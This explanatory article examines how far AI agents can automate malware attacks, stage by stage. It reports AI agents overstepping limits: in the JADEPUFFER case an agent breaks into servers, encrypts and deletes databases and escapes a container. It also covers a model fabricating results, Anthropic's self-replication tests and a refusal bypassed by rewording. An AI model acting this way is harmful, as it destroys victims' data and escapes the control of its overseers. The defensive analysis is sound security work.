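# Can AI automate the full malware lifecycle, and which stages are hardest?

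## What the malware lifecycle is and what automating it means

Malware is software made to harm, spy on or extort the users of a computer system. Examples include ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, programs that secretly copy passwords, and worms, which spread from machine to machine without a person's help. To use malware, an attacker has to pick a victim, find a way in, get the program running, keep it running and reach the machines that hold something worth taking. The malware lifecycle is this whole sequence, from the first look at the victim to the final theft or damage.

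For most of the history of computing, skilled people have done the difficult parts of malware attacks, but attackers have lately begun to hand some of the work to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and a goal and letting it choose each next action from the results it sees. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts is called a scaffold. An attack is end-to-end automated if it covers every stage of the lifecycle and no person chooses or repairs steps along the way, though a person may have set the goal at the start.

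### One intrusion, stage by stage

Take an invented case. A criminal group decides to extort a tile wholesaler with 200 employees, three warehouses and an IT department of two.

The first stage is reconnaissance. The group looks at what the wholesaler exposes to the internet, collects staff names, and learns that employees working from home log in through a server that nobody has updated for a year. The next stage is entry, in which the attackers use a known flaw in that server or a warehouse clerk's password that leaked from another website. They must then get their own code running on the machine they have reached. Once it runs, they have a foothold, or working access to a compromised machine.

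Footholds are easy to lose. On Sunday night the IT department installs updates and restarts the server, and on Monday the clerk changes her password. Persistence means keeping the foothold through events like these. The attackers also have only a clerk's rights, which give them access to the stock list and not much else, so they try to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator who can read and change everything.

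All this time the wholesaler has security software, and one of its two IT people reads the alerts, more carefully on some days than others. Evasion means avoiding detection, analysis or removal by the defender's people and software. It is hard to place in a list of stages because the attackers have to keep it up from the first scan until the ransom note, and one careless action late in the intrusion can undo weeks of undetected work.

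The accounts and the backups are on other machines. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, usually by picking a particular next machine for a reason. It would take the wholesaler's attackers to the backup server, which would give them leverage. In propagation, the malware copies itself to further machines, and the copies go on spreading. This would put the ransomware on every terminal in three warehouses, and perhaps on a supplier's network too, whether the attackers wanted that or not. The last stage is theft or damage, when the group copies the customer records, encrypts the accounts and the backups, and sends its ransom demand.

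Most of these stages have names in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the MITRE Corporation, an American not-for-profit, first released in 2015. MITRE calls an attacker's goal at a given moment a tactic and the way of achieving it a technique. For example, persistence is a tactic, and each way of surviving a restart is a technique. Propagation has no tactic of its own and falls mostly under lateral movement.

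MITRE prescribes no order, and real attackers skip stages and return to them. The cyber kill chain, an older model that computer scientists at the defence company Lockheed Martin described in 2011, does arrange an attack in phases, so that a defender can put a control at each phase and disrupt the attack there. The same reasoning applies to an automated attacker. If an agent can handle only seven of the eight stages in the wholesaler's case, a person has to do the remaining one or the attack stops there.

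### Three things that people call AI malware

Headlines about "AI malware" cover three arrangements, and they differ in where the model sits and when it works.

A model may help write the malware before the attack. The programmer uses it as a coding assistant, and the finished program contains no AI. A related example is a phishing kit, which steals logins through fake web pages without infecting any machine. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports signs that the makers of one such kit built it on Lovable, a platform that generates software from plain-language requests. This help saves labour before the attack and may let less skilled people write malware. On the victim's machine, the malware behaves like any other program, and an analyst who captures a copy can work out in advance what it will do.

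Model-calling malware queries a language model while it runs, to obtain code or decisions. Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which regularly surveys how attackers use AI, announced the first such families, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and described the approach as "still nascent". Part of such a program does not exist until the model writes it, so a captured copy is less informative. However, the malware needs a working connection to a model. If the model returns faulty code or the model's owner closes the account, the malware loses the functions that code was meant to provide.

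In the remaining arrangement, an agent conducts the intrusion itself. The model replaces the human operator and usually runs on the attacker's side, not on the victim's machine. The FBI, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), called one such tool, ARTEX, an agentic platform that automates "multiple phases of cyber intrusions at machine speed". ARTEX belongs to a family of frameworks for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, frameworks like it manage sub-agents that work through reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the attacker's final objective. Such an agent may use very little malware. With a stolen password, it can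 log in and use the same tools as the company's own administrators, so the term "AI malware" hardly fits.

These categories overlap. In May 2026 Google described malware in which a model interprets the state of the infected system and generates the next commands. This is model-calling malware by design, but it behaves much like an agent. The distinction still matters for judging evidence. In February 2026 Google listed malware with a built-in connection to a model separately from agentic AI, in which it then saw attackers only "beginning to show interest". A surge in malware written with a coding assistant would be bad news for defenders, but it would be almost no evidence of whether software can run an intrusion from beginning to end.

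### Automation is older than AI

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world in May 2017 without using a language model or needing an operator to choose targets or repair failed steps. Each copy searched for other machines, broke into them through a single flaw in Windows file sharing, installed itself, encrypted the files, displayed a ransom demand and kept searching. On a loose reading of the definition above, WannaCry came fairly close to end-to-end automation.

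People had done the hard work in advance by finding the flaw and writing an exploit for it, known as EternalBlue. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and every copy of the worm carried the same one. The exploit was all the worm needed to infect a vulnerable machine, but the worm had no alternative when it failed. Machines with the patch Microsoft had released two months earlier were safe from this route of attack. The worm also checked whether a certain web domain, which nobody owned, was live. When a security researcher registered the domain, new copies found it live and shut themselves down. The worm could not detect that this was happening, whereas a human operator would have noticed within the hour and changed the code.

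This is why a program's ability to spread by itself is little evidence of what AI can do. The more important question is whether a system can adapt to machines that nobody prepared it for. A laboratory worm from the University of Toronto illustrates this kind of adaptation. According to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, it queries open-weight models (models whose parameters are public, so anyone can run them on their own hardware), identifies the weaknesses of each machine it reaches and puts together an attack for that machine. A patch that would have stopped WannaCry closes only one of this worm's routes.

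"Adapt" covers several degrees of skill. The least demanding is to recognise which of many known weaknesses a machine has and use the right one. Writing a working exploit from last week's public notice of a flaw is harder, and finding a flaw that nobody has reported is harder still. The Toronto worm could find only known weaknesses, though some were too recent to be in its models' training data. The least demanding skill would be enough against the tile wholesaler, whose server has gone a year without updates. Much of the real world resembles the wholesaler. Mike Wilkes, a security chief interviewed by TechTarget, said large companies tend to be careless about known flaws, weak passwords and misconfigurations. But Trevor Horwitz, a security chief at another firm, said real networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory because they have inconsistent settings and security tools in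 unexpected places.

### How Google grades attackers' autonomy

Google has made the best-known attempt to assess how far attackers have come. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers who increasingly move beyond basic prompting and deploy autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Google grades this development in numbered stages, described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* as an "LLM maturity timeline" (LLM stands for large language model). Mancini's (2026) news report for The Hill, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, gives the current stage as Stage 5, in which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. This is a stage on Google's scale, not the fifth stage of an intrusion.

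Mancini's headline repeats the title of Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). That title goes further than the grade, which describes attacks that automate several stages rather than all of them and still involve an operator, so they are not end-to-end as defined above. Google's own forecast also puts sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the future. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company expects them within three to six months, which from mid-November means between February and May 2027. Google did report one operation that ran with no human in the loop, but the automation covered finding and exploiting flaws, which happens near the beginning of the lifecycle. The announcement also promoted a Google product for defending against such attacks.

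"At least one human operator" could mean a criminal who approves every command or one who enters a list of companies in the evening and reads the results the next morning. The difference matters to the wholesaler's two IT people because the second criminal can attack hundreds of firms in the same week. Still, at least Google's claims changed over the autumn. In September, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's analysts had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild".

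### What "hardest" means

There are two reasonable ways to measure how hard a stage is for AI, and they can give opposite answers. One is reliability, or how often the AI completes a given step correctly over repeated attempts. The other is how much work humans still have to do to prepare the stage, direct it, or fix it when it goes wrong.

How often models fail at a stage doesn't show whether that stage needs a person. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online. Help Net Security linked them to a large amount of model-written code that is "claimed to work" and doesn't. An agent that can try each draft on a test copy of the software and keep the one that runs may still need no person, even though these failures make exploit writing look hard. By contrast, a model could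 probably draw up a sensible list of companies to extort, but a criminal group may prefer to choose the victim itself, since its members are the ones who will go to prison if they pick badly.

Failures also differ in their consequences. A scan that finds nothing wastes a few seconds, but a clumsy action that sets off an alert on the wholesaler's network may lose the attackers everything they have gained. A modest failure rate in evasion is therefore more serious than a very high one in drafting code.

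Researchers count failures mostly in benchmarks and cyber ranges (isolated networks for practising or testing attacks), where they can run the same attack many times. They learn how much human work remains mostly from investigations of real incidents, often by people who work for companies that sell protection. These investigations also over-represent attacks that are easy to detect. The current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", in GTIG's phrase, and leave traces that make them easier to catch. If some attackers use stealthier agents or human operators, fewer of their intrusions will appear in published reports.

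There are three views of how far automation has gone. Some people think models still fail too often to run a whole intrusion unsupervised, and that this unreliability is the main limit on automated attacks. Others think end-to-end automation has already happened but has yet to become common. A third group thinks attackers automate parts of the lifecycle while people still choose the targets, direct the work and step in when an agent gets stuck.

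## The case that unreliability is the main brake

People who hold this view accept that language models can help with almost every stage of an attack, but they doubt that models are reliable enough to work unchecked. If a model writes a program that crashes, a human attacker can fix it in a few minutes. When malware runs alone on a victim's machine, nobody is there to fix mistakes, and one bad step can end the whole attack. Proponents therefore expect attackers to keep people in charge until models get individual steps right far more often than they do now. A security company in November 2025 and an international scientific review in February 2026 stated this view most clearly.

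### Netskope's virtual-machine test

*The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), written by Jan Michael Alcantara for the cloud security company Netskope, examines whether malware could consist of little more than requests to a model, which would leave security software hardly any malicious instructions to recognise. It considers separately whether a model will produce malicious code and whether that code works.

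OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo gave Netskope the code at once, and GPT-4 refused only until Netskope changed its approach. To test whether model-written code works, Netskope had each model write a program that checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and answered true or false. This is a small part of evasion. Security analysts often open suspicious files in virtual machines to limit the harm malware can do, and malware that detects one can hide its malicious behaviour.

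The researchers ran these programs on a virtual machine on a desktop computer, on a cloud desktop (a virtual machine that an office worker uses over the internet) and on an ordinary physical machine. Each model had 20 trials per setting. A program passed only if it ran without crashing and gave the correct answer.

| Setting | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop virtual machine | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | no result published |
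| Cloud desktop | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Physical machine | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | no result published |

High scores on the physical machine are weak evidence that a program can detect virtual machines, because one that always answered "this is not a virtual machine" would pass every trial there and fail every trial on the other two machines. GPT-4 came close to that pattern, with 3 passes on the cloud desktop and 18 on the physical machine, so most of its programs probably missed the signs of a cloud desktop. Overall, GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor, passing 31 of 60 trials compared with 32.

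Netskope concluded that this kind of malware was "currently constrained by its own unreliability" and considered this a significant hurdle to automating the full malware lifecycle.

The GPT-5 results weaken that conclusion. GPT-4 passed 3 of 20 trials and GPT-5 passed 18 of 20. Even in a sample this small, chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference. The 95% confidence intervals for the true pass rates are about 3% to 38% for GPT-4 and 68% to 99% for GPT-5. Netskope acknowledged that the bottleneck "appears to be closing rapidly" and that the main difficulty had moved to GPT-5's safeguards. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for plainly malicious code, it returned a harmless variant. An attacker might call that unreliable too, but it is a kind of refusal, and a model with weaker safeguards might not do the same.

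The main test covered models that were more than two years old, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-5 had been available for about three months when Netskope published, and by November 2026 it was well over a year old. Netskope presented the post as the first stage of a planned series but does not appear to have published another test.

The task is also unrepresentative, because most of what malware does is easier to check. Copying a file or logging in to a server either works or visibly fails. When a model-written program crashes, malware can send the error message back to the model and request a corrected version, but when the program runs and gives the wrong answer, nothing on the machine reveals the mistake. The right answer may also be of little use to an attacker. Real employees work on cloud desktops, so malware that correctly recognised one and shut down would sometimes miss a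 genuine victim.

An attacker who wants a working check can have a model write it in advance, then test it and include the version that works. Netskope's figures therefore matter most for malware that has to obtain new code on each victim's machine. They matter much less for an agent that runs on the attacker's own server and can test its code before using it.

How much reliability an attacker needs depends on their business. A criminal who infects 50,000 home computers with password-stealing malware can tolerate a step that fails one time in ten, because 45,000 victims remain. The group attacking the tile wholesaler has only one old server to get through, so it can tolerate much less failure. Failures also put the first criminal at risk, since every copy that misbehaves is another chance for someone to notice it and send it to a security company, but probably not enough to stop him.

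### Losing the thread in a long attack

In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry them out autonomously. They knew of no report of a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the real world. The nearest case they cited was a 2025 intrusion in which, by the estimate of the AI's developer, Anthropic, the model did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. Anthropic also said that the model had invented some of its results.

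Bengio and colleagues say the gap exists because AI systems cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They say agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation, and fail to recover from simple errors without human help.

Suppose an agent has broken into the tile wholesaler. It might run an irrelevant command, such as a search for payroll records on a machine that only prints warehouse labels. It might lose track of what has happened and break into the same server twice, or keep trying a password that the clerk has since changed. It might fail to recover from a mistyped folder name and repeat the same command forty times. A competent person would sort out any of these in a minute or two. The wholesaler's IT staff might notice the forty failed commands.

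Netskope measured a different kind of unreliability. A model could write every program correctly and still forget which machines it controls, so GPT-5's 18 passes barely weaken Bengio and colleagues' argument. The problem they describe is also more worrying for an attacker, because even small failure rates compound over a long sequence of steps.

The weakness of this case is the age of its evidence. The four sources behind the list of failures date from 2023 to 2025. They include the 2023 paper on PentestGPT, an early penetration-testing tool built on language models, and Anthropic's documentation for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4. Elsewhere in the same review, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. With ability growing that fast, the listed failures are weak evidence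 of a lasting limit. Bengio and colleagues write "cannot yet" and don't claim that the limit will last.

AI hacking skills are also hard to measure. Most tests examine one skill in isolation rather than a full attack, and scores can differ greatly between tests that sound alike. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one. A model may score too high because the test questions were in its training data, or too low because the testers gave it a poor scaffold. Outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown. The scaffold problem weakens the unreliability view in particular, since an agent that loses track of an operation under one scaffold may keep good notes under another.

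The finding did not reassure security practitioners. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find flaws and write exploits, and so can mount more attacks with less expertise. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* similarly advised security teams to plan for operations that people lead and AI speeds up. By Anley's reasoning, even if unreliability does hold back full automation, it limits the damage much less.

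### The evidence from late 2026

By the second half of 2026 the view seems to have had few defenders left, at least in Netskope's form. The closest to a late defence came from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. For Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Sara McBroom collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found that 12 had turned up on customers' machines. Most of the rest were demonstrations, files that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, or ordinary malware that borrowed a famous AI brand. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money. McBroom concluded that making malware and getting it past a defended network are separate problems, and that malware authors had not yet managed to use AI for the second, harder one.

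McBroom's records from customers' machines end in June 2025, which weakens this evidence. The next month, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LAMEHUG, the earliest known sample of malware with AI built into it, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). McBroom also searched by hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, so she would have missed new versions of the programs in her collection. Her count would also leave out intruders who log in with stolen passwords and leave no malware behind.

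McBroom does not mention a model failing in any of the twelve cases. Seven of the samples were versions of the FunkSec ransomware, whose developers probably wrote part of it with a model's help. She describes none of the twelve as querying a model while running. In her account, security software stopped them, including the software her employer sells.

Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, offers similar evidence from analyzing malware. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), published in November, she said that in her current job she had not, to her knowledge, analyzed any malware written fully by AI. But Kaye works mostly on advertising fraud, where she might not expect to see much of it, and she explained that the clearest signs that a model wrote a program, such as tidy comments, disappear when the program is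 compiled. She was also talking about who wrote the code, not who ran the attack.

The rarity of fully autonomous attacks is weak evidence that unreliability is the main brake, because several other things could explain it. Criminals may already earn enough from people with AI assistants, or they may not trust a machine to negotiate a ransom. The models may also refuse. Google's analysts reported in September that they had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks in the wild, which fits all of these explanations equally well. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that fully automated, end-to-end "advanced" attacks were unlikely to arrive by 2027. That forecast covers only advanced attacks, and an attack on the tile wholesaler would not need to be advanced.

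Some of the model-calling malware that researchers have caught looks unreliable. *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (SecuriTricks, 2026), a summary of earlier Unit 42 research, describes an information stealer whose connection to GPT-3.5-Turbo did not work and served only as "AI theater". Another sample successfully used a model to judge whether a machine was safe to infect before installing anything. This is close to the task Netskope set, except that the model made the judgement itself instead of writing a program to make it.

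CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco's Talos research group described in September, goes further in the same direction. This Windows malware gives four commercial models a fixed menu of next steps, such as stealing data or setting up persistence, and takes whichever option gets the most votes. The models write no code, so their programming mistakes can't break the process, and the vote offers some protection if one model chooses badly, though not if all four make the same mistake. Help Net Security reported that Talos confirmed from the code that the voting works as designed, but the copy had dummy account keys and nobody saw it run from start to finish. CLOSEDQUORUM therefore shows how a malware author might work around models' unreliable programming, but not that the models choose well. In May, Google had been more confident about another such program, PROMPTSPY, which it took as a sign of a shift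 toward autonomous attacks.

The best recent support for the unreliability view comes from Anthropic, a company that has warned of the opposite danger. In October 2026 it published experiments on whether AI models could copy themselves from device to device. Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and 30 billion makes a medium-sized model.) Bengio and colleagues described the same pattern much earlier. The models struggled even though the conditions were easy. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* notes that the test network was emulated and the exploit trivial.

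But the result covers only models small enough to run on hijacked devices, and an attacker whose agent stays on a server can use a much larger model. Anthropic expected the limit to be short-lived, saying that small models could be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models for laboratories and governments, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

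## The case that end-to-end automation has already happened

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world. Five months later a security company announced one, and in November Google reported a different "first". People who think end-to-end automation has already happened rely mainly on these two cases. Both seem to involve real criminals rather than artificial laboratory conditions, but outsiders can see only what the two companies chose to publish.

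### What the agent did in the JADEPUFFER attack

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described what his team at the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented case of agentic ransomware, an extortion attack that a language model drives from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is the team's name for the unknown operator, though many later reports use it for the agent.

The attack began on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications with language models. A known flaw let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in. The agent searched the machine for passwords and access keys, including keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, read the copies and deleted them. It then scanned the internal network, found a file store that still had its default password, and took a file of credentials from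 it. To keep its access, it scheduled a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

Clark believes the real target was a second server, which held a company's production database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores other software's settings. The agent logged in to the database as its most powerful user. It attacked Nacos in several ways at once, using a flaw from 2021 and a default signing key public since 2020, and created an administrator account for itself. For about eight minutes, it also tested whether it could break out of the database into the machine running it.

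The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it rewrote the demand to include the exact number of records. It went on to delete whole databases, ranking them by "ROI" (return on investment) in its code comments.

Nearly every stage of the attack on the tile wholesaler, apart from propagation, has a counterpart here. Clark stressed that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated. He thought the novelty was that a model had chained them together to attack neglected machines.

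### Why Sysdig thinks a model was in control

Sysdig never saw the model itself, so Clark inferred its presence from the programs the attacker sent to the Langflow server. There were more than 600 in a short period, with comments throughout explaining what each step was for and why one target mattered more than another. Language models write such comments by default, but people rarely do so in a command they will use only once.

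The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show who was directing the attack, because a person who pasted requests into a chatbot and ran the code it returned would leave the same comments. The number of programs and the pace are more informative, and the pace is clearest in the episode that most news coverage reported.

The agent created an administrator account in Nacos and tried to log in twelve seconds later, but the login failed. Within another twelve seconds, it was trying a default password and preparing a new, simpler one. Nineteen seconds after that, it deleted the account, recreated it with the simpler password, and used a different method to compute the scrambled form in which Nacos stores passwords. The next login worked. The agent went from the failed login to the corrected program in 31 seconds, and Clark argues that a person would need much longer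 to read the error, find the cause and write the fix.

Clark calls this an accurate diagnosis, which may be slightly generous. The agent changed the password and the method of scrambling it in the same step, so it's unclear which change made the login work. Other repairs suggest more strongly that the agent understood the error. When a storage service replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next program read that format. When the database failed to delete something because other data depended on it, the next program handled the dependency. When Nacos rejected a forged login because its owner had changed the default key, the agent stopped forging logins and used its other routes.

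These repairs contradict one of the weaknesses Bengio and colleagues list, that agents fail to recover from simple errors without human help. This agent recovered from several in one attack, and none of the recoveries seems to have needed a person. The timestamps don't rule out that a person watched the screen, approved each step with a keystroke or started each phase by hand, but they make it very unlikely that a person wrote the fixes.

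Clark also says that the agent came across ordinary written text on the target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, and that it did so again in sessions weeks apart. A conventional attack script would have ignored the text, so this may be the best sign that a model was reading results and choosing what to do next. But this evidence is harder to assess than the rest. Clark published neither the text nor the action, probably because attackers would learn from them, so outsiders have to take his word for it.

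He also listed the Bitcoin address, though he admitted that it was an open question. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model would have seen it many times in training and might have reproduced it when it needed an address. But it is also a live wallet, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received. Sysdig could not tell whether the model made the address up, in which case any ransom would go to a stranger, or the operator controls the wallet. The address is evidence of a model only if the model made it up.

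### What the operator contributed

Sysdig could not see the operator's side of the attack, so Clark did not know what instructions the agent had received. This matters a great deal for the claim of autonomy. The operator might have written only "Find a company and extort it", or might have written twenty pages listing which software to look for, which old flaws to try and what to encrypt, and so made many of the agent's choices in advance. In a mass credential theft that Google described earlier in 2026, the attacker did give the agents prepared sets of instructions, and planned, built and ran the whole campaign in under six hours, according to ITPro.

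The database password is the largest known gap. Clark wrote in his article that Sysdig had not seen the agent find it and that its origin was unknown. Days later he told the news site CyberScoop that someone had obtained the credentials in an earlier compromise and supplied them to the operation, according to HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. A person had also chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. CyberScoop wrote that the agent "didn't accomplish every step", though Clark still described the attack as end-to-end.

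HSToday found no contradiction between the interview and Sysdig's original claim. This is defensible, since a person can set the goal of an end-to-end attack, and handing over a password before the agent begins is arguably part of the setup. Still, the password opened the server that mattered most. If the wholesaler's attackers gave an agent the administrator's password to the accounts database, the agent could do a lot of damage without showing that it could have got in by itself. JADEPUFFER's agent did break into the Langflow server through a flaw, but it was given the password to the more important one.

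Aaron Walton, a threat analyst at the security company Expel, objected that secondhand coverage had overlooked the operator. He said that a human was directing the model and that this person looked unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The operator let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the decryption key and, in Walton's reading, failed to supply a Bitcoin address.

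Walton criticizes the idea of AI that picks its own victims, and he is right about this case. His criticism does less to weaken Clark's other conclusion, that an attacker no longer needs much expertise to run ransomware. The attacker here was an amateur who got as far as encrypting a production database, which is fairly good evidence for that conclusion.

### The lost key

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and, according to Clark, never stored it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the encrypted records even by paying the ransom. A copy might conceivably survive in the logs of the agent, which read the output of its other programs, but Clark treats the key as gone.

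The stolen data may not exist either. According to a comment in the code, the agent had backed up the databases to another server before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of any backup. The ransom note also cited a stronger form of encryption than the database applies by default. The attack destroyed a company's data but was nearly useless as extortion, because the attacker had nothing to sell and perhaps no way to collect the money.

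The agent repaired mistakes that blocked its next action, such as a failed login or an undeleted database, within seconds or minutes. It did not fix the missing key, which caused no trouble during the attack and would have mattered only when a victim paid and asked for the data back. Similarly, some programs in Netskope's test ran without crashing but gave the wrong answer. The lost key is fair evidence for the view that unreliability is the main obstacle, but an attacker who only wants to destroy data does not need a key.

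### Was the first machine a decoy?

Security companies run decoy machines, known as honeypots, which look vulnerable and record what attackers do to them. Clark calls the first machine only a Langflow instance, but several details suggest it was a honeypot. He mentions that a stolen file ended up "inside the jail", meaning a confined space that keeps a program away from the rest of a computer, and that Sysdig logged the file as a captured artifact. Someone had planted the text that the agent read, and Sysdig had an unusually complete record of the attacker's programs.

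A follow-up report adds to the suspicion. On 20 July, Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server and entered through the same flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had listed that flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were exploiting. A company that had just read about the break-in to its own server would normally fix the flaw, unless it wanted to watch the attacker return.

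Even if the first machine was a decoy, the agent's behaviour there and the 600 programs were still real. But it is easier to maintain access to a decoy than to a working company's server, because nobody is trying to remove the intruder. The scheduled task that maintained access is weak evidence of persistence on a defended server if only the researchers noticed it.

The second server is harder to identify. Clark describes it as a victim's production machine, but Sysdig has not named the owner. If he is right, a real company lost 1,342 records. This server was also poorly defended, because its database accepted logins from the internet to its most powerful account, which is a basic security mistake.

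### The second visit

The operator returned in July with ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program that targets about 180 types of file, including those in which companies store trained AI models. Clark estimated that rebuilding one such model could cost between $75,000 and $500,000. ENCFORGE protects its encryption key so that the attacker can recover it later, which fixed the most embarrassing mistake of the first attack. The extortion email address was the same as before, but the new ransom note gave no Bitcoin address and asked victims to write for payment instructions. This change would make sense if the model had invented the first address, though plenty of ordinary ransomware does the same.

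These improvements came between sessions, and Clark attributed them to an operator investing in better tools. He did not say whether a person or a model wrote ENCFORGE. The agent had not noticed the problem with the key during the first attack, and it seems likely that a person did.

Clark's best evidence of autonomy in the second attack is another repair. The agent was inside a container, an isolated environment in which a server runs one application, when its attempt to download the ENCFORGE ransomware failed. It wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, correcting each in turn until one could reach the machine outside the container, copy the ransomware there and run it.

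As Clark describes it, the final script was to copy ENCFORGE out of the container, but the agent had just checked and found that the program wasn't there. Unless a later download succeeded, there was nothing to copy. Clark gives no count of encrypted files, and he saw no sign of data theft. The episode is good evidence that the agent could revise its own code quickly, but much weaker evidence that the second attack worked.

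### How much rests on one company

Nearly everything known about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig, as WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* pointed out. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), updated in October, still described the case as a single vendor's claim. Sysdig also had a product to sell. When it launched a set of AI security tools at the Black Hat conference that summer, it cited JADEPUFFER as the first documented case of ransomware "run end to end by an AI agent" and called AI-powered defence "no longer optional". This doesn't make the account false, and Sysdig published enough detail for specialists to find weak points in it, including the ones above. But nobody outside the company seems to have checked the underlying records.

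Others have been more cautious about calling JADEPUFFER the first attack of its kind. The notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August episode with Clark as a guest, describe it as "one of the first documented cases" and also mention "the direction of a threat actor". Google said in September, about two months after Sysdig's first article, that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks, so its analysts either meant only attacks they had seen themselves or did not count JADEPUFFER.

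Heath Renfrow, co-founder of the recovery firm Fenix24, thinks defenders should worry less about the label. He told Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, that a victim ends up with stolen credentials and destroyed data whether or not the attacker used AI. He was concerned that an agent can do in minutes what took an experienced operator several hours, so the wholesaler's two IT people would lose most of the time they have to react.

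### exploit_agent

Google's November 2026 case is strongest in finding flaws, where JADEPUFFER was ordinary. JADEPUFFER's agent used old flaws that other people had found, while the system Google calls exploit_agent works out flaws itself from the patches that software makers publish.

Because a patch shows where a flaw was, exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after each update, infers what the update fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it against websites that have not yet installed the update. Several agents share the work, using both leading commercial models and models on the operator's own machines. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also describes an exploit for a previously unreported flaw that Google believes a criminal developed with AI, but it does not claim that an agent then launched the exploit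 unaided.

Google found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google's central claim that attackers had used such systems "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". The claim covers the first three steps below, and the evidence for the rest is thinner.

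| Step | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw from a patch | exploit_agent does this unaided |
| Writing an exploit | exploit_agent does this unaided |
| Launching the exploit | exploit_agent does this unaided |
| Exploring the victim's internal network | scripts on the server |
| Guessing passwords | scripts on the server |
| Keeping access to a web server | scripts on the server, one of which removes rival attackers' tools |
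| Stealing data | victims' data on the server, with no proven link to an exploit from exploit_agent |

A script on a server may have run automatically after each successful exploit, been started by hand, or never been used. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* says only that the scripts "could support" later activities. NDTV notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected. The stolen data proves that the operator had victims, but the operator could have reached them by other means.

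News coverage often did not separate these steps. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, a stronger claim than the Google sentence he quotes. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* said the system wrote working exploits. Neither article gives a success rate, and the many broken exploits that followed the October PHP patches suggest that many drafts fail, though this may hardly matter to an attacker targeting thousands of websites.

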